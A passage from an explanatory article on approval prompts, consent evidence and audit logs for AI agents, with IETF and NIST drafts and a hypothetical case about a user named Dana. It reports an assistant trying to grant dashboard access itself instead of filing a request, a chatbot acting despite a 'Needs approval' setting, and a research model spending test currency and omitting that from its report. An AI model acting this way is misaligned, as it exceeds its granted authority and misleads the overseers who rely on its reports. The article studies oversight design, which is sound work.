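The five commercial agents tested had the opposite strengths. Most let users change permissions later, but they tended either to ask constantly or to leave the decision to a model that users could hardly see or control. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was fairly open about this. Its automatic review had a visible setting and was off by default, but users couldn't set it separately for each tool.

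The Claude chatbot was less open. It created the email draft despite the "Needs approval" setting, and the browser's log marked the call as needing no approval. That log is firmer evidence than the chatbot's own explanation. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. Someone who chooses that setting expects to give the approval herself, so the label should make clear if a model may give it instead. Because the products' code is closed, the researchers could judge only what they saw as users. The companies may have changed these details since.

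Consistency is the strongest argument for a reviewing model. Fatigue doesn't affect its decisions after 50 prompts, and a company that finds a weakness can correct it for everyone at once. But if the model mistakes a common phrase for consent, it may do so for thousands of users, whereas distracted people make mistakes that differ from one person to the next. An attacker can also study the model at length.

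The strongest argument for asking the person is that they may know something the reviewing model doesn't. Dana may know that Bob's company is about to become a customer, or that it is a competitor. If that isn't written anywhere, no model, however capable, can work it out from the tool call. Dana is also the person entitled to decide. But her knowledge protects her only if she reads the question, and Anthropic's testers mostly didn't notice even commands that they needed no special knowledge to refuse.

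This suggests giving models and people the work each does better. A model can screen the many routine calls for danger, while fixed rules enforce the limits the user has already set. The user can then answer the few questions about what she wants. Screening alone isn't enough. Yan's automated review found every overreach action, but people still approved nearly half of them, so the remaining prompts have to give people a reason to stop and think.

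Yan suggests that when someone sets an "ask" rule, the interface could show examples of the actions the agent will ask about and estimate how many there will be, so that "ask" doesn't look like a safe middle option. Yan also suggests that for an action the user can reverse, a short countdown could replace the question, and the action would go ahead unless she cancelled it. That would save effort on harmless steps, but it would be a bad way to handle email, since the agent would send the message if she didn't respond.

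Anthropic's figures on plans suggest that it would also help to show doubtful steps in a plan. People rejected 39% of the plans, and even if some of those only needed a better approach, the people who rejected them had evidently read them. A plan appears once, before the work begins, and describes the work in terms of the task instead of one command at a time. If the assistant's plan in June began "Send the June price list to Bob, who hasn't had one before", Dana would see the doubtful step while she was still deciding what the job should include.

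## What records a later reviewer needs

Suppose the June price list reached Bob, and Dana says she never asked for that. Dana, her employer or the company that makes the assistant might investigate, but they can use only what the host and the mail service recorded at the time.

### Two logs of one message

Say that Dana answered a prompt about the message to Alice in May with "always allow", and the host saved this as a rule for any use of the mail tool. In June it sent the list to Bob without asking her. The mail service's log has two lines:

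```
9 Jun 14:02:11  token accepted  scope=send  mailbox=dana-work
9 Jun 14:02:12  message sent    to=bob@other.example
```

The host could keep a fuller record that links the message to the decisions behind it:

| Field | Entry for the June message |
|---|---|
| **Agent** | The assistant Dana connected in March |
| **Acting for** | Dana |
| **Instruction the assistant cited** | Dana's message of 12 May, "Email the May price list to Alice" |
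| **Grant** | Rule 7, version 1, which the host saved on 12 May |
| **What Dana saw and approved** | On 12 May, `prices-may` to `alice@partner.example`, with "always allow". In June, nothing |
| **Action** | Send `prices-june` to `bob@other.example` |
| **Decision-maker** | Rule 7, automatically |
| **Validity** | Rule 7 was in force at 14:02:11, with no expiry date and no limit on uses |
| **Outcome** | The mail service accepted the message at 14:02:12 |

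A reviewer would reach different conclusions from the two:

| Question | From the two-line log | From the linked record |
|---|---|---|
| **Who acted?** | Some program with a valid token | Dana's assistant |
| **For whom?** | Presumably the mailbox's owner | Dana |
| **Under which grant?** | The March connection | Rule 7, version 1 |
| **What had Dana approved?** | Sending email in general | One message to Alice, and a rule that may have been broader than she realized |
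| **Was the action covered?** | The token's scope covered it | The rule covered it, but the instruction didn't |
| **Was the grant still valid?** | The token was | The rule was, but the assistant had already carried out the instruction |

The two-line log suggests that nothing went wrong. The linked record supports Dana and shows that the fault was a rule the host saved too broadly. The record could also have counted against her if it had contained a message from 9 June in which she told the assistant to write to Bob, because the reviewer could then conclude that she had forgotten the instruction.

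The record should include the grant's version, because Dana may edit the grant later. It should also include the grant's wording and the call's arguments, so a reviewer can recheck whether the grant covered the call. An entry such as "covered: yes" isn't enough, because the software that made it may have failed. The tool's version matters too, since a tool can change its behaviour and keep its name. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called ETDI, in which a tool's provider signs each version of its definition, so a record could identify the version that ran.

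### Errors from recording access and instruction alike

If the assistant uses Dana's own login, the log shows Dana sending the message, and her word is the only evidence that she didn't. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that shared credentials leave gaps in accountability. It adds that agents running commands under a user's account undermine non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something even if that person denies it. When consumers share their logins, a company may struggle even to tell an agent from a human.

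In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* (November 2026), Vivek Vuppala, who has built several AI products for businesses, points out that when an agent uses a shared administrator account, the log shows only a service account. A reviewer can't tell from the log who wanted the change or whether anyone approved it.

A field such as `approved: true` is ambiguous as well. Dana may have read this message and clicked yes, a rule set in May could have matched it, or a reviewing model may have let it through. The fix depends on which of these happened. If Dana clicked yes to something she hadn't asked for, as Yan's participants often did, the prompt she saw may need work. If a rule matched, someone should narrow it. If a model let the message through, its developer needs to see the case. The record should therefore name the person, rule or model that allowed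 the action, and "approved" should mean that a person decided about this particular action.

Investigators also need to fix the problem without disrupting other tasks. If the token is the only recorded link between the message and Dana's permissions, their only option is to revoke it, which stops every legitimate task that uses her mail. If the rule's number is recorded too, they can delete rule 7 and keep the mail connection working. They can also search for other messages the assistant sent under rule 7 since May to check whether Bob was the only unintended recipient.

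### A one-time request from start to finish

Vuppala follows one request through such a system. The employee, Emily, is hypothetical, but the problem arose in a real test. A tester mentioned to an assistant, whose job was to file access requests, that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day. The assistant tried to grant the access itself instead of filing a request.

1. **Request.** Emily has a customer review tomorrow. She asks the company's assistant, "Can you get me view access to the Acme usage dashboard?"
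2. **Particulars.** The workflow takes her identity from her signed-in session and finds her account in the analytics application. The assistant searches a catalog that lists only what she may discover, and asks her to choose if two dashboards match. From then on the workflow uses system identifiers, which stay accurate if someone renames the dashboard.
3. **Policy check.** The workflow confirms that Emily is assigned to Acme and may request viewing access.
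4. **Confirmation.** The assistant shows Emily exactly what it will submit. When she confirms, the workflow records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for viewing access. If the assistant doesn't use this authority, it expires.
5. **Submission.** The request system compares the submission with the record, verifies the caller, accepts the match once and returns a tracking number.
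6. **Decision.** The designated approver signs off. A separate provisioning service takes the details from the workflow record and ignores anything the assistant says about them. It checks that Emily is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard, then asks the application to grant access.
7. **Result.** The assistant checks whether Emily's own account can now open the dashboard. A licence problem could still block it, in which case the assistant tells her so and sends the access team the request number.

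Emily and the approver make separate decisions. In step 4, Emily authorizes the assistant to request access, but she cannot grant it herself. Recording this as "Emily approved access" would attribute the approver's decision to her.

The record also determines what happens when something changes along the way:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| **The reply in step 5 gets lost, and the assistant sends the identical request again** | The system returns the original tracking number and creates no second request |
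| **The assistant asks for a different dashboard or access level** | Emily has to confirm again |
| **Emily says the owner is out and asks for access directly, and the assistant tries to grant it** | The application refuses. The refusal goes into a log that the assistant can't edit, linked to the original request |
| **Emily moves off the Acme account before the provisioning service acts** | The workflow pauses for review |

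An identical retry should keep its original number, because a reviewer who saw a new one would think that Emily had asked twice. If the request changes, it needs a new number so that she doesn't appear to have agreed to something she never saw. The log should include the refused attempt even though it changed nothing, because it shows that the assistant tried to go beyond its task.

The four recorded items wouldn't be enough for a later reviewer. Vuppala adds that an approval should expire and that the record should state what Emily saw. He gives no results for the design but proposes testing it with three runs: the normal path, a direct attempt to grant access, and a lost reply. All three begin with the same successful sign-in, so a sign-in log would look the same whether the system worked or failed. Only the run with the approver's decision should change what Emily can see.

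### Naming the agent in the token

The mail service can log which agent acted only if something in the request identifies it. One place for this is the access token, which often consists of signed entries called claims. The `sub` claim, for "subject", can identify the user, while the `act` claim, for "actor", identifies the agent acting for that user:

```json
{
  "sub": "dana-work",
  "act": { "sub": "agent:dana-assistant" }
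}
```

The actor claim is part of the published Token Exchange standard, so services can already use it. The July framework by Liu and colleagues, still a draft, adds details for agents. In its tokens, `sub` must contain Dana's identifier at the mail service, so the service can immediately identify her mailbox. An optional field holds her identifier at the company that runs the assistant, so investigators can match the two companies' logs. The companies could also use this field to connect her activities across both services, so the framework recommends including it only when an audit requires it.

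If the assistant hands the job to a mailing agent, the framework adds an entry that identifies both agents, the time, the delegated policy and the record of Dana's original consent. The assistant and the authorization server both sign the entry. The IETF draft *OAuth Actor Receipts* (April 2026) would let a service check the earlier agents in a chain without relying only on the issuer of the latest token.

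Actor claims show who acted and for whom. In Dana's case, the June token would correctly identify her and her assistant, even though she hadn't asked for the message.

### A signed record of what the user confirmed

To record the approval itself, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Evidence and Audit Trail for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, propose putting evidence of it in the token. The host asks for evidence when it requests the token. The authorization server shows Dana a description of the operation, waits for her answer, then signs a record of what it displayed and what she did. For the May message, the record might look like this:

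```json
{
  "id": "urn:uuid:(a unique number)",
  "user_confirmation": {
    "displayed_content": "Send prices-may to alice@partner.example",
    "user_action": "button_click",
    "timestamp": 1778580000
  },
  "as_signature": "(the server's signature)"
}
```

The timestamp counts seconds since the start of 1970 and corresponds to 10:00 UTC on 12 May 2026. Each service that receives the token should log the evidence number, the time, a summary of the displayed text, the operation it performed and the outcome. This would be a large improvement on the two-line log.

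The draft's recommended values for `user_action` include a button click, a PIN and a hardware key. They also include `implicit_consent`, although the draft defines a user confirmation as an explicit action. A reviewer who checks only that a signed confirmation exists could mistake inferred consent for an explicit action.

An optional part of the record grades how far the system went beyond the user's words, from "none" to "high". Turning "buy cheap headphones" into a $50 limit counts as "medium", and turning "plan my trip to Tokyo" into flight, hotel and itinerary tasks counts as "high". The grade alone doesn't show what the system decided or why. The record can also refer to the agent's original proposal, which lets a reviewer compare what the agent requested with what the server authorized. But the draft defines no way to retrieve the proposal, so an outside reviewer would need help from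 whoever runs the server.

The signature in the record covers only the record's number and the confirmation. While the record stays inside a signed token, the token's signature protects everything else. If the record is separated from the token, a reviewer can still verify that the server recorded a click on that text at that time, but the signed part doesn't identify Dana, the assistant or the rule that the mail service enforced. A reviewer therefore needs the token as well. The service should archive the token only after it expires, because anyone who finds a working token in a log may be able to use it.

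Nobody confirmed anything in June, so the server would have no new evidence to sign. If the host was still using a token from May, or one derived from it, the token could contain a genuine record of Dana's click on the message to Alice. A reviewer would have to notice that the displayed text and the action don't match. The July framework recommends that services set a maximum age for evidence and decide whether to refuse older evidence or ask the user again.

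According to the evidence draft, its signature proves only that the server recorded a confirmation. The server controls both the consent page and the signing key, so a compromised server could create a false record. For stronger proof, the draft recommends adding the user's own signature or an independent audit. IETF's *OAuth Subject Key Binding* (2026), a September draft, would link a user's key to the user identified in a token, so a service could check the user's signature. It doesn't define how users register their keys or what the signed evidence should contain.

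Another approach uses the whole token as evidence that someone authorized one operation. In IETF's *Txn Challenge* (2026), a June draft, the agent takes a challenge to the authorization server, which obtains any required approval and issues a token describing the approved operation. The agent then presents the token to the service.

None of these drafts is a standard. The evidence draft is an individual submission, so it has no formal standing at the IETF. Its latest version dates from 23 June 2026 and expires on 25 December.

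### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST began its project with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposed demonstrating how existing identity standards apply to agents. NIST published it as an initial public draft on 5 February and took comments until 2 April. The next major step came on 27 October, when *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) presented principles for building such systems.

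More than 600 responses to the concept paper helped shape the ten tenets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under the tenets, each agent should have its own identity, separate from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. What an agent may do should be kept separate from what it decides to try, and there should be a tamper-evident record of its actions that the agent can't alter.

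A common way to make a log tamper-evident is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one. If someone later changes or deletes an entry, the hashes no longer match, and a reviewer can see where. But the reviewer can't tell from the hashes whether an entry was true when it was written.

A reviewer can trace the message Bob received to Dana, because she launched the assistant, but can't tell from that whether she asked for the message. The record therefore needs a separate entry for the instruction.

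The tenets are principles in a blog post, and a product can't yet pass or fail them as it could a technical specification. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. It plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers, followed by a practice guide in its SP 1800 series.

### What an approval record can't prove

The evidence draft claims to prove that the user "reviewed and approved the operation". Its record contains the displayed text, the user's action and the time, none of which shows that the user read the text. NIST warns that prompt fatigue also weakens the accountability that approval was supposed to provide. The server could also record when the prompt appeared, so that a reviewer could notice if a page of text was answered in one second. A longer delay would not show that Dana read the text, because she might have been on the phone.

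Dana may not have given the approval herself. In the evidence draft's main example, the agent opens the consent page in the user's browser, and if it pressed "Allow", the server would sign the same record as if Dana had clicked. Vuppala would accept a signed-in session for routine requests but wants a passkey tap or a biometric check for riskier ones. If the record includes how the user approved the request, a reviewer can give a hardware key more weight than a click.

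The record of an agent's actions also shouldn't come only from the agent. For instance, the OpenAI research model that spent a stranger's test currency left the spending out of its report.

### Keeping the original words private

A record can also misattribute an instruction. Suppose a supplier's document in Dana's folder contains the line "copy Bob on price changes", and the host's later summary of the conversation includes "Bob should receive price changes". If the host copies the summary's wording into the instruction field, a reviewer will conclude that Dana asked for it. To avoid this, Zhou and Zhang emphasize provenance, meaning where information came from. The instruction field should therefore contain Dana's original words and a reference to her message, with the assistant's interpretation in a separate field.

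Saving every prompt in full would preserve the source but also create a large store of private material, including other people's emails. Liu and colleagues warn in the July framework that even the short text on a consent page can reveal someone's finances or health. If that text is in the token, every service that receives the token may log a copy.

The framework therefore requires systems to minimize personal data in this text and recommends using identifiers instead of ordinary sentences, but the evidence draft requires the server to record exactly what it displayed. An entry such as "operation 8841" protects Dana's privacy, but a reviewer can't learn from it what she saw unless someone has kept the full description. The framework refers readers to the evidence draft for detailed guidance on how much to record and how long to keep it, but the June version has only two general sentences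 on privacy.

Splitting the record would satisfy both needs. The host could keep Dana's words and the prompt's text where only she and an authorized investigator can read them, and give the mail service just a record number and a hash of the text. In a dispute, the host would produce the text and the service would check it against the hash. Someone could guess a text as short as "Send `prices-june` to Bob" and confirm the guess by hashing it, so the host should add a secret random value before computing the hash.

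The host also has to decide when to delete the text. Deleting it early limits what a thief could steal, but an investigation may start after the deletion. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, the evidence about the test currency would have been gone two months before anyone looked for it.
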